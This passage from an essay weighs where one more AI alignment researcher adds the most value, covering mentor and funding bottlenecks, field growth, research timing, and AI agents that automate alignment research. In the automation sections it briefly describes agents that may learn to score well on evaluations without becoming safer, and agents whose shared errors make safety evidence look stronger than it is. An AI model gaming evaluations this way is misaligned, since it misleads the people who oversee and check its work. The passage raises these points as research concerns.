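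A fellowship can also hide the shortage of mentors. A mentor who can take four people at a time can train 16 a year in three-month projects, but supervise only four in permanent jobs. The field can therefore produce trained juniors much faster than it can employ them.

Another 2026 forum post argues that the tightest bottleneck is in work other than research. It counts about seven fellowships for programme managers, operations staff and similar roles, with around 300 participants a year. It reports that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies may attract hundreds of applications but no more than five from people who meet the basic requirements. The post announces a training programme for these roles, so its writers had a reason to emphasise the shortage. It explicitly makes no claim that such staff have more impact than researchers.

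The argument is plausible where one manager makes several research posts possible. Zurek similarly suggests that a good head of operations might let an organisation hire several more researchers, and that research managers are scarce even though they need not be great researchers. Someone with moderate research ability who is good at organising people could then add more by supervising projects than by running one.

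Other evidence suggests that part of the shortage comes from how employers select candidates. In 25 interviews with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and people who hire for it, one hiring manager said at least 20 candidates in each round looked qualified to advance. One applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a post managing a small team. If employers are overlooking suitable people, better assessment could relieve the shortage without more candidates. A commenter on Zurek's review similarly argued that environmental, labour and health movements have employed organisers for decades, so the field may simply not be looking for them.

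These sources are not fully independent. Zurek's conclusions about mentors draw heavily on the MATS interviews, and the conclusions about funders rely heavily on posts by Coefficient Giving's own staff. Zurek, who had been in the field for only four months, acknowledges this. Nearly everyone who has published on the question trains researchers, funds them or wants to recruit them. The shortage of senior supervisors is the best-supported claim, because employers, trainers and disappointed applicants all describe its effects. None of these sources measures how much research another supervisor would add.

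### How much money is coming

Whether money is the bottleneck depends on which funders will support a project. Zurek thinks Coefficient Giving probably supplies well over half of all philanthropic funding for the field, but it avoids some categories of project entirely. An extra dollar may therefore be worth little to a research group that Coefficient Giving likes and a great deal to one it won't support. One forum contributor argues that research charities have plenty of money while lobbying organisations are still short of it.

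Anthropic's IPO could change this. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that the company reached a value of $1.5 trillion, and that its seven founders' pledge to give away 80 per cent of their shares was worth $112 billion at the offer price. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites estimates by the news site TechCrunch of about $80 billion in shares held by Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, $23 billion in employees' pledges and $53 billion in matching donations from the company, or $156 billion in total. The employees' pledges may include some of the founders' shares, so adding the $112 billion to this total could count those shares twice.

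It is much less clear how much will reach alignment research. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers. Employees choose their own causes, and charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope to benefit. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that AI safety research will be among the main recipients. If it received a tenth of the $156 billion over ten years, it would gain almost $1.6 billion a year. That would exceed Coefficient Giving's expected commitments for 2026 if those are only slightly above $1 billion. A hundredth would provide about $160 million a year, which would be useful but far from transformative.

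The money also won't arrive all at once. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and some may put them into funds that pay out to charities much later. The sums also depend on the share price. In February 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, investors valued the company at $380 billion, about a quarter of its value at the flotation. If the share price fell as steeply as it rose, the donations would shrink just as fast.

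### What more money does to the value of each person

This invented example shows how extra money changes which input is the bottleneck. Suppose there are 45 juniors, ten mentors who can each supervise four juniors, and three grant-makers who can each assess enough applications to fill 12 posts a year. The number of productive juniors is then the smallest of four limits: available juniors, supervised places, posts that funders can assess and posts they can afford. Each column of the table shows how many productive juniors one more unit of each input would add.

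| One more unit of | Money for 30 posts | Money for 60 posts | …and a fourth grant-maker | …and two more mentors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money for a post | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grant-makers | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mentors | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Juniors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Doubling the money raises the number of productive juniors only from 30 to 36, because the grant-makers can't assess any more juniors. A fourth grant-maker raises it to 40, at which point mentors become the bottleneck. Another junior then adds nothing until two more mentors join. Real limits are less strict, but the order in which they are reached still matters, because a large donation can make grant-makers and senior researchers more valuable while adding very little to the value of another junior.

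Alignment may already be in the second column. Zurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 grant-makers work on AI safety worldwide. If they distributed $1 billion a year, each would be responsible for $17 million to $33 million. One more grant-maker might therefore handle $20 million a year, though that money would eventually have done some good without them. If the newcomer's judgement makes the $20 million do 5 per cent more good, their work is worth about $1 million in grants a year. If funding doubled but staff numbers stayed the same, existing grant-makers would have to decide more hastily, so the newcomer's improvement would probably exceed 5 per cent.

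This shortage is already easing. Longview Philanthropy went from four grant-makers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled. Growing faster might make their decisions worse, because new grant-makers need guidance too. Funders often hire fairly junior people, partly because hiring a senior AI safety specialist takes that person away from other work that is short of experienced people. A junior person with good judgement may therefore be worth more at a funder than in a research group with no time to supervise them. Some critics doubt that people with little experience can judge policy projects well, and the same doubt could apply to technical projects.

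More money makes a senior researcher more valuable if it pays for juniors who would work under them. The gain is smaller if the senior researcher is already in the field and has to give up research to supervise. In the strict example, a senior researcher who takes on four juniors adds four units of output. If supervising reduces their own research by 1.5 units, the net gain is 2.5. Someone who enters from industry and can supervise straight away adds the full four units, plus whatever research they still have time for.

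For a junior researcher, the effect depends on how funders spend the money. If they pay for research managers or attract supervisors from other fields, the junior's prospects improve. If they lower the funding bar and offer more stipends for independent work, the junior is more likely to get a grant but may achieve only a quarter of what they would have with a mentor. In that case, a newcomer's marginal value hardly rises.

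Money can also produce more senior researchers, though slowly. In the forum discussion about the word "constrained", one participant thought that ten times as many people as good as the 20 best safety researchers would make a huge difference. Another replied that nobody knows in advance who these people will be. It may take five or ten years to find out, while most newcomers get support for only one or two. On this view, a past shortage of money partly caused the present shortage of senior people, which gives funders a reason to support promising juniors for longer, even if they add little at first.

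The bottleneck also differs between agendas. Many interpretability researchers work at AI companies, which set their own headcount and won't necessarily hire more people when donors have more money. Agent foundations depends more on donations, but it has only eight people. Suppose two of them can each supervise four juniors, and 12 juniors want to join. More money for stipends would help only until the eight supervised places were filled, which may be one reason funders haven't expanded the agenda despite its apparent fifteenfold advantage. A researcher who can work alone or supervise others could still benefit from much of that advantage. A junior who needs a mentor might add nothing, and could do more in interpretability if a supervised place there would otherwise stay empty.

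## Joining now or later, in a growing and partly automated field

Today's headcount can be the wrong measure of how crowded an agenda is, because a researcher who joins this year will work on the same problems as next year's recruits as well as current colleagues. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, now do some of the work too.

### All the effort before the deadline

If alignment researchers have to finish their work before some deadline, such as the day a company deploys a system too powerful to correct, success depends on how much work everyone has done by that day. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) applies logarithmic returns to this case, so the chance that an extra unit of work makes the difference is proportional to 1/x, where x is the total work done by the deadline.

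If a field of N people grows by a fraction g each year, the work it does over T years is

N × [(1 + g)^T − 1] ÷ ln(1 + g)

With five years to go, a field of 600 people growing at 21 per cent a year will supply about 5,000 researcher-years, compared with 3,000 without growth. An extra researcher-year is therefore worth about 40 per cent less than one would estimate from the present headcount. The reduction is 18 per cent with two years to go and 67 per cent with ten.

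The totals should also include past work. A field that had always grown by 21 per cent a year would already have done about 3,150 researcher-years of work. Adding these to both totals gives 8,150 and 6,150, and the reduction falls to 25 per cent.

The growth rate may well be higher than 21 per cent. In 2022, a model by the compiler of the September 2025 headcount predicted 484 technical staff by 2025. The count found 620, though a more thorough search may explain some of the difference. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that documented work on safety and alignment inside the company rose by 77 per cent between January and September, partly because some staff moved from other subjects. If the whole field grew by 50 per cent a year, it would do nearly 10,000 researcher-years of work in five years.

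Growth affects the choice between two agendas only if they grow at different rates, and then the ratio of their headcounts can mislead in either direction. The table assumes that interpretability grows by 21 per cent a year and that both agendas have the same logarithmic curve. The last row adds the invented figures for past work used earlier, 600 researcher-years for the larger agenda and 200 for the smaller.

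| Effort counted | Interpretability | Agent foundations | Advantage of agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present headcount | 122 | 8 | 15 |
| Next five years, agent foundations stays at 8 people | 1,020 | 40 | 26 |
| Next five years, agent foundations grows by 50% a year | 1,020 | 130 | 8 |
| The same, plus past work | 1,620 | 330 | 5 |

Someone who expects funders to expand agent foundations should therefore count on much less than a fifteenfold advantage, unless returns there are still increasing.

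All this assumes that the growth would have happened without the newcomer. Cotton-Barratt also models the opposite extreme, in which a field grows in proportion to the work it has already attracted, so raising the total to date by one per cent raises every later total by one per cent. An extra researcher-year is then measured against the 3,150 already done instead of the 8,150 done by the deadline, which makes it worth 2.6 times as much. The first model is probably closer for most juniors, because much of the coming growth depends on large donations that they do not influence. The second is more plausible for someone who founds an organisation or trains others.

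### Steady progress and short leads

When effort grows exponentially and returns are logarithmic, progress is linear. If total effort R grows by a fraction g each year and progress is a × ln R, each year adds the same amount, a × ln(1 + g). Cotton-Barratt uses this result to infer the value of extra effort from a field's rate of progress. Suppose resources for medical research grow by 3 per cent a year and the research adds about six months to healthy life expectancy every decade, or 0.6 months a year. Then each 3 per cent increase in total resources adds about 0.6 months to healthy life expectancy.

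By the same reasoning, one extra researcher-year moves a large field only slightly. At 600 people, the alignment field does one researcher-year of work every 15 hours, so an extra researcher-year puts it 15 hours ahead of where it would have been. After five years of growth, the field has about 1,560 people and works faster, so that lead shrinks to under six hours. After ten years, it is about two hours.

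Most research brings forward a result that somebody else would have reached later. Cotton-Barratt points out that the average value of research would be the right measure only if work left undone now could never be done. Otherwise, the estimate has to include the extra progress at each future date until the rest of the field catches up.

The value of a lead depends on how the result does good. If a better way of monitoring AI systems prevents some harm every year, finding it six months early is worth half a year of that benefit. If it matters only when a catastrophe would otherwise occur, the lead helps only if that deadline falls within it. Suppose having the method in time would lower the risk by 100 microdooms, and the deadline has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any given year. A six-month lead is then worth about 5 microdooms. If nobody else would have found the method for ten years,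 the lead is worth about 65.

A researcher in agent foundations is likely to have a longer lead over other groups than one in interpretability, where another group may publish something similar within months. This is largely because interpretability is more crowded, so anyone who has already divided by total effort should not add a second bonus for the longer lead.

### Reasons to work early and reasons to wait

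Nobody knows when the deadline is, and this uncertainty favours early work. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to come in two years or in ten. Counting past work, the alignment field will have done about 4,600 researcher-years by the early date and 21,200 by the late one. If the value of an extra researcher-year is inversely proportional to that total, one done now is 4.6 times as valuable if the deadline is early, so 82 per cent of its expected value comes from that case. Using the average of the two totals, 12,900, would understate the expected value by about 40 per cent. The value should instead be calculated for each deadline and then averaged.

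In 2015 Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to compare AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the five decades after that. Their median estimates were that the early case was 0.22 times as likely, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much total work. Multiplying these makes work on the early case 3.3 times as valuable. If the field's growth is self-reinforcing, the result reverses and work on the later case is about 1.5 times as valuable. Only five to eight people answered each question, and their estimates of the ratio of total work ranged from 1.4 to 30, so the figures mainly show that neither case was negligible.

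Other reasons concern the kind of work, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord set them out in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. The main reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what it will look like, so someone who spends a decade making one type of AI safer may learn that it was the wrong type, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done too early could have less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

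On the other hand, a change of direction is worth more the sooner it happens, since it improves everything that follows. Early training is useful for more years. Work that makes the field grow can also compound, and Ord suggested that an early hour of recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has stages that must be done in order, though Ord was least sure how much weight to give this last reason.

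When Ord wrote, the median expert in one survey gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, about 25 years away. Ord advised spending the next decade mostly on setting direction and growing the field, and leaving most research on specific risks until later. That decade has passed, and researchers can now study systems that behave in some of the ways they worried about, so nearsightedness about future risks is now a weaker reason for delay.

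A shorter horizon also weakens the case for training and recruiting. With five years left, a researcher who trains for two more years has three left to use the training, so it must raise their output by two thirds to make up for the lost time. A year spent recruiting one extra person who starts two years from now uses one researcher-year and adds three. With only two years left, either choice would take time from research and add none before the deadline.

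The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* addresses a similar question about money. In its model, funders should generally spend faster than they do. If the median date for human-level AI is 2030, the best spending schedule beats a constant one by at least 12 to 39 per cent, depending on how hard the problem is. With a median of 2050, the gain is 2 to 12 per cent. But the model represents other people's research poorly and holds diminishing returns fixed over time, and these two factors matter most for a newcomer. In the later essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord concludes more cautiously that a community unsure of the date needs a portfolio of work suited to different dates.

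### How much research AI agents do

OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed without help 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success rates varied widely by kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 35 per cent for launching them and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate.

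The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. The researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day. A small charity has to pay list prices, which OpenAI doesn't pay for its own models. However capable the models are, a theorist on a stipend will therefore be able to use agents far less than an interpretability researcher at a large company.

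Each OpenAI researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent time per calendar day, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). This is not the same as adding 5.7 researchers, since agents fail at many tasks and people give them work they would never have given a colleague. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. That is a guess at the agents' total value, and it doesn't show whether they make the next human colleague more or less valuable.

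### When agents lower a person's marginal value

Suppose agents raise the total effort in an agenda tenfold. If the agents would run whether or not the newcomer joined, the newcomer adds one unit of effort to a total ten times as large. If each person can direct only a limited number of agents, and money for agents is plentiful, the newcomer adds ten units. The table gives the newcomer's marginal value as a multiple of what it would be without agents.

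| Returns curve | Agents run without the newcomer | Newcomer brings a full share of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.1 | 1 |
| Square root | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| Straight line | 1 | 10 |

AI agents that can do a newcomer's work reduce the value of adding that person, unless the agenda has no diminishing returns. If returns are logarithmic and agents multiply everyone's effort by ten, including the newcomer's, the newcomer adds no more value than before. Automation raises the value of another person only if the agenda has plenty of good problems left and a shortage of people limits how much useful work the agents can do.

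AI agents can already replace much human work on alignment problems with a clear score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. This task stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means no improvement on the weak model, and 1 means the strong model does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at about $22 per agent-hour.

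In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents on ten problems, including deception and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. They asked 28 experienced safety researchers to each spend up to eight hours devising a method. The agents beat the best human method on all seven problems for which people submitted ideas, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 in model fees, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

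The comparison overstates the agents' lead. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so part of its lead is luck. Results on small models also may not carry over to production models. When Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best ideas on a production model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. Even so, a newcomer who plans to spend three years improving scores on existing benchmarks is only slightly ahead of the agents, which may be able to do much of the work for less than the newcomer's salary.

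### When judgement becomes the scarce input

People keep their advantage over AI longest in work whose results nobody can score. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' authors rejected both attempts. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after tests on poor data, and neither changed its basic approach after the first day. The test covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the agents' papers.

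In political economy, Hall and Myers's *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026) similarly found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist's published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people were still pivotal when agents created benchmarks, especially in forming the ideas. This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that human ideas didn't help, probably because Chen and colleagues' agents already had a score to improve, while someone creating a benchmark has to decide what the score should be.

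Good judgement about experiments is less scarce than it was. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose experiments when the research problem is fixed and another agent writes the code. The best model reached the same result as the best human expert with less than half as much computing and at about a thirtieth of the cost. The leading models' efficiency on this measure had been doubling every three months. At OpenAI, pretraining researchers credited people with all the core ideas behind one model released in September, but by November some described developing ideas together with an agent. Infobae reports that one researcher had no confidence that the human lead in ideas would last. A newcomer who counts on better judgement should therefore expect its value to last for some years at most, and perhaps much less.

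Supervision may stay scarce for longer. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks, along with computing power. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. Work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that take a person a long time to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

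Suppose agents in one agenda produce 1,000 apparently sound results a year and its staff can check 300 of them. Doubling the number of agents would not increase the number of checked results, but hiring someone who can check 30 a year would raise it by 30. This favours people who can already tell good research from bad, and MATS's interviewees likewise thought that senior researchers gained most from AI tools. Junior researchers whose main skill is running experiments compete with the agents, and those who still have to learn judgement need time that their mentors could spend checking the agents' results.

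*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why checking matters so much in alignment. Researchers can't test whether a powerful system is safe by deploying it, so they rely on indirect evidence and have to judge how much it proves. Training agents to win human approval removes only the errors people notice. Agents built from the same model may also repeat one another's mistakes, so ten papers that rest on the same false assumption can look like ten independent reasons to think a system is safe.

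This makes good supervision more valuable, but not necessarily every extra supervisor. If reviewers share the same blind spots, an eleventh reviewer will miss most of what the first ten missed. Someone with a different background, or someone who improves the checking methods, may add more.

Automation will therefore affect people within an agenda differently. In interpretability, agents can take over many of the experiments, but people still have to judge whether an explanation of a model is true and matters for safety. In agent foundations, a proof is easy to check once someone has stated the theorem, and Hall and Myers note how quickly AI is solving open problems in mathematics. It is much harder to check whether someone has chosen a definition of agency worth proving theorems about. A theorist who is good at choosing definitions could direct AI to write many proofs, and the shortage of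 theorists would then limit the agenda's output less than it does now.

Timing also matters more when agents are about to do a lot of research. If a researcher finds a result in 2027 that agents could reach in 2028, it arrives one year earlier. A tool that the agents will use keeps its value for longer. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can work on without gaming them. If agents will do the equivalent of 10,000 researcher-years of work before the deadline, a better evaluation that makes that work 0.1 per cent more useful adds the equivalent of ten researcher-years. An evaluation that makes the work 0.1 per cent less useful, because agents learn to score well on it without becoming safer, loses the same amount.

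## How one person can estimate the margin and choose

A researcher choosing between two agendas only needs to know which is worth more and by roughly how much, not how many microdooms each is worth. This comparison takes fewer guesses because errors common to both estimates cancel.

### A score for each agenda

Each agenda gets a score:

score = importance × tractability × fit × non-replaced share × supervision ÷ headcount

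Importance times tractability is the value of one per cent more effort, with one of the two agendas set to 1. Fit is the person's expected output relative to a typical newcomer's, assuming normal supervision. The non-replaced share is the part of that output that would not have happened anyway, after allowing for what displaced people go on to do. Supervision is the fraction of normal output the person would reach with the available mentoring. Headcount measures crowding, but total effort up to the deadline is a better measure if the person can estimate it.

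Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher has an offer from a group in agenda A, which has 120 people, and could instead join agenda B, which has 8. One per cent more effort is worth three times as much in A as in B. The researcher would be twice as productive as a typical newcomer in A and about average in B. The group in A has a runner-up who would produce half as much as the researcher and has no other useful work to do, so the non-replaced share in A is 0.5. Hardly anyone else would do the work in B, so the share is 0.9. But nobody in B has time to supervise the researcher, which cuts their output to a third.

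| Input | A | B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance × tractability | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Fit | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Non-replaced share | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 |
| Supervision | 1 | 1/3 | 3 |
| Headcount | 120 | 8 | 15 |
| Score | 0.025 | 0.0375 | 0.67 |

B scores one and a half times as much as A. The last column shows why. Apart from headcount, the ratios multiply to 10 in A's favour, but A is 15 times as crowded. In general, joining the more crowded agenda is right when

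ratio of importance × tractability, times ratio of fit, times ratio of non-replaced share, times ratio of supervision > ratio of headcounts

A crowded agenda can meet this condition with a modest advantage on each of the four inputs. A twofold advantage on each gives a combined factor of 16, which outweighs fifteenfold crowding.

### Changing one input at a time

B's lead is small enough that an error of more than 50 per cent in one input can reverse the choice. The table changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed.

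| Change | A | B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.025 | 0.0375 | B |
| A's post would otherwise stay empty (share 0.9) | 0.045 | 0.0375 | A |
| B's crowding advantage is 5, not 15 | 0.025 | 0.0125 | A |
| A's importance × tractability is 5, not 3 | 0.042 | 0.0375 | A |
| The researcher finds a mentor in B | 0.025 | 0.1125 | B |

The first two changes are quite likely. Employers leave posts empty when they can't find anyone good enough, and in the earlier example, counting past work and five years of growth cut the crowding advantage from 15 to 5. Finding a mentor has the largest effect, so a researcher who prefers B should look for one before refining any other number.

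Some inputs change together. A's non-replaced share is 0.5 because the runner-up would produce half as much as the researcher. If the researcher's fit were 3 instead of 2, the runner-up would produce only a third as much, and the share would rise to two thirds. This 50% increase in fit would double A's score to 0.05.

Several inputs will usually be wrong at once. Suppose each of the five ratios has a two-in-three chance of being right to within a factor of two, and the errors are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale. Then there is about a 40 per cent chance that A is really the better choice. If B had scored ten times as much as A, that chance would be about 7 per cent.

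Ratios can also mislead when the value of an agenda depends on how hard alignment is, so it is better to average the microdooms for each agenda before taking the ratio. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, one per cent more effort removes 3 microdooms in A and 1 in B. If it is hard, there is more risk to remove, and the figures are 10 in A and 30 in B. The averages are then 6.5 for A and 15.5 for B, which favours B. Averaging the ratios instead would seem to favour whichever agenda is in the numerator, because the ratio of A to B is either 3 or 1/3, and both it and the ratio of B to A average 1.67.

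### Counting each fact once

The easiest mistake to make with this score is to enter the same fact twice. Someone who knows that B has no spare mentors might lower supervision to a third, then lower their fit to a third as well because they expect to struggle. Counting the shortage twice would drop B's score from 0.0375 to 0.0125, and A would appear to be twice as good. Fit should describe how the person would do with normal supervision, so that the mentor shortage affects only one input.

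It is just as easy to count neglect several times. A forum contributor who supported the ITN framework noticed that a neglected problem can score well on all three factors, since it remains serious because nobody has dealt with it and looks tractable because nobody has tried the obvious approaches. The contributor suggested rating every option's importance and tractability as if nobody were working on it. A commenter objected that splitting an overall judgement into three parts and multiplying them together again loses information at each step. That objection is fair for someone who already has a good overall judgement of what one more person would add, but most people choosing between agendas don't have one.

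A simpler remedy for this score is to write one sentence of justification beside each input. If "hardly anyone works on this" is the justification for tractability, the non-replaced share and headcount, at least one of the three probably needs changing.

### Checking the answer by doubling the staff

A better way to check an estimate is to use a different method, not the same formula with new inputs. The forum contributor who catalogued the pitfalls of ITN estimates prefers to ask what would happen if an area's staff doubled. For technical work on catastrophic risks from AI, the contributor guessed that this might mean about 400 more people, with much the same mix of skills and agendas as the present staff, and the institutions to house them. Each year they might produce about as much value as the field does now, or half as much if returns are diminishing. The last step is to judge how much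 the field's achievements in the past year were worth.

Someone who knows individual organisations better than whole fields could instead start by asking what one more group of about 30 people would achieve. They would have to allow for failures, since it may take several attempts to get one successful group.

To apply this to A and B, the researcher would list what each agenda produced last year and ask how much more they would pay for A's results than for B's. The spreadsheet accompanying Arb Research's 2025 review lists agendas and their papers, so it is a reasonable place to start. Suppose A's results were worth six times as much as B's, and doubling the staff of either agenda would raise the value of its results by half. Each extra person in A then adds 0.5 × 6 ÷ 120, or 0.025, and each extra person in B adds 0.5 × 1 ÷ 8, or 0.0625. These figures are for typical recruits who arrive with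 their own supervisors. Adjusting for this researcher's fit, non-replaced share and supervision leaves A at 0.025 and reduces B to about 0.019.

So the check favours A, while the original score favoured B. The two methods agree only if A's past year was worth less than 4.5 times B's. The disagreement gives the researcher two judgements to reconsider. Either A's results last year were less valuable than they seemed, or one per cent more effort in A is worth more than three times as much as in B.

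The check is biased against agendas whose value depends on a rare breakthrough. If B is one of these, the researcher should value the chance B had, at the start of the year, of producing a breakthrough, as well as what it actually produced.

### What employers, teams and funders know

Other people already know several of the inputs. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* suggests asking hiring managers how much the applicant would achieve in the role, how much the other candidates would achieve, and what those candidates would do if they didn't get the job. Suppose the manager thinks the applicant would produce 10 units and the runner-up 7. If the runner-up would otherwise add 4 units elsewhere, hiring the applicant adds 10 − 7 + 4, or 7 units, and the non-replaced share is 0.7. An applicant who skipped the last question would estimate that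 share at 0.3.

80,000 Hours also proposes asking the organisation how large a donation it would prefer to the applicant's work. The answers are only a rough guide, for the same reasons that the surveys of employers were so hard to interpret. A manager who wants to fill the post also has a motive to exaggerate the gap between the applicant and the runner-up. It probably helps to ask how far the runner-up trailed in the last hiring round and where that person works now, because the manager no longer has anything to gain from that round.

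A newcomer can ask a research lead what the team would do with five more people. If the lead immediately names five projects and someone to supervise each, the team has room for a newcomer. If the lead would first need to hire a research manager, the team is short of mentors. If the projects sound much less interesting than the team's current work, returns are diminishing quickly. Asking about five people works better than asking about one because almost any team can find something for one more person to do.

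Funders know which projects narrowly missed getting money. The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* warns donors against assuming that their money pays for a charity's average work, or even its best, and describes the kinds of project the fund might support at different levels of funding. Researchers can use such lists to see what kind of project their own grant would displace. If good proposals in B keep failing for lack of money while A's funders are lowering their bar, B is short of money, and another applicant there won't fix that.

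The lists have limits as evidence. In one, the Long-Term Future Fund presented the most promising applications it had turned down for lack of money. The post also asked for donations, so the fund had a reason to pick appealing examples. A later list from the fund mixed narrow acceptances with narrow rejections, which makes it a better guide to where the bar is. All of these examples are fictionalised, so they show what kind of project sits near the bar but not how many there are.

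### When to stop calculating and try the work

Nobody else can tell a researcher how well they would work without a mentor. The researcher in the example estimated a third of normal output, but that figure might be an average of two different possibilities. Suppose they have a one in four chance of working just as well alone and a three in four chance of producing only a ninth of their normal output. B then scores 0.1125 in the good case and 0.0125 in the bad one.

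A researcher who commits to B straight away can expect the average, 0.0375. One who first spends three months on a project in B, then stays if it goes well and otherwise moves to A, can expect about 0.047 on average, a quarter more. If five years remain for useful work, the trial takes 5 per cent of that time, so it is worth doing even if the project itself produces nothing. If only one year remains, the trial takes a quarter of it, and the researcher would do slightly better to commit to B at once.

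The calculation assumes that A's offer stays open and that three months is long enough to give a clear answer, but neither is certain. MATS's interviewees often found three months too short, so the researcher may need to choose a project that would expose the problem early, such as one where they have to pick the question themselves.

A trial is better than more calculation when the choice depends on something about the person, such as fit or the need for supervision. A trial is much less useful when the choice depends on how hard alignment will be, because a few months in either agenda will hardly change a sensible person's view of that difficulty.

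Trials can also help other people. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* points out that a discovery is worth more to somebody whose community will act on it, which suggests that a researcher who tries B and leaves should publish the reasons. It also guesses that a community should spend between 5 and 30 per cent of its resources on research into priorities and on testing new approaches, though that range is little more than a hunch.

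The researcher could also work in A first and then move to B. If two supervised years in A would teach them to work in B without a mentor, they would score 0.025 a year for two years and 0.1125 a year for the next three. The average over five years is 0.0775, about twice the score for going to B at once. The plan depends on the skills carrying over and on B staying small in the meantime. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the skills of mechanistic interpretability, or reverse engineering, transfer well to important and neglected problems outside it. This offers some support for the first assumption, but less for a move into pure theory.

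### When many people make the same estimate

Suppose that 20 researchers in the same position all calculate that B is better than A, and all join B. B's score is 0.3 divided by its headcount, so it falls to A's level of 0.025 once B has 12 people, and the first four newcomers are right to join. Each researcher's calculation was correct for an agenda of 8 people, but with all 20 there, B has 28 and scores about 0.011, less than half as much as A. Supervision would probably be worse too, since even more people would be looking for a mentor.

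The remedy is to divide by the expected headcount instead of the current one. If the 20 can't communicate and have no way to tell themselves apart, each should join B with a probability of about one in five, which brings B's expected headcount to 12. In practice, they could ask B's three or four senior people how many others have been in touch.

Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, model a similar decision among scientists who want credit for solving an important problem. In their example, the renowned Alice, the mid-career Bob and the less experienced Carol each decide whether to join a race to decipher ancient symbols. Alice should enter whatever the others do. Either Bob or Carol can also gain by entering, but if both do, both end up worse off than if they had stayed out. This makes two outcomes stable, so Bob and Carol each have to predict what the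 other will do. Bergstrom and his co-authors think it more plausible that Carol stays out, because entering by mistake would hurt her more than it would hurt Bob.

Researchers can crowd into one problem even when they all know what the others are working on. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, show that researchers who compete for the value of their discoveries put too much effort into the most rewarding areas. To illustrate their simplest case with invented numbers, suppose that two problems are worth 16 and 10, that one researcher has a 50 per cent chance of solving either, and that two researchers working on the same problem have a 75 per cent chance. If both choose the larger problem, the expected value is 12 and each can expect a share of 6. Neither will switch, because the smaller problem offers only 5, even though the total would rise to 13 with one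 researcher on each. The second researcher on the larger problem expects 6 but adds only 4 to the total, and the other 2 comes from the first researcher's share.

This is the same confusion between average and marginal value, but here researchers have a selfish reason for it. Someone who cares only about reducing risk would choose the smaller problem. But grants, jobs and citations reward a researcher's share of the credit, so even people who care a lot about risk may drift towards the larger one.

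Mandler (2011) finds that when scientists all choose the project with the highest expected value, slight variations on existing work can crowd out new lines that would eventually generate more value through the projects they lead to. A newcomer can correct for this by including later projects in the estimate of importance. In Mandler's model, the problem can also shrink when scientists communicate less or when some of them like taking risks. Researchers who all rely on one published ranking of agendas may therefore do worse than researchers who disagree, because disagreement spreads them across more agendas.

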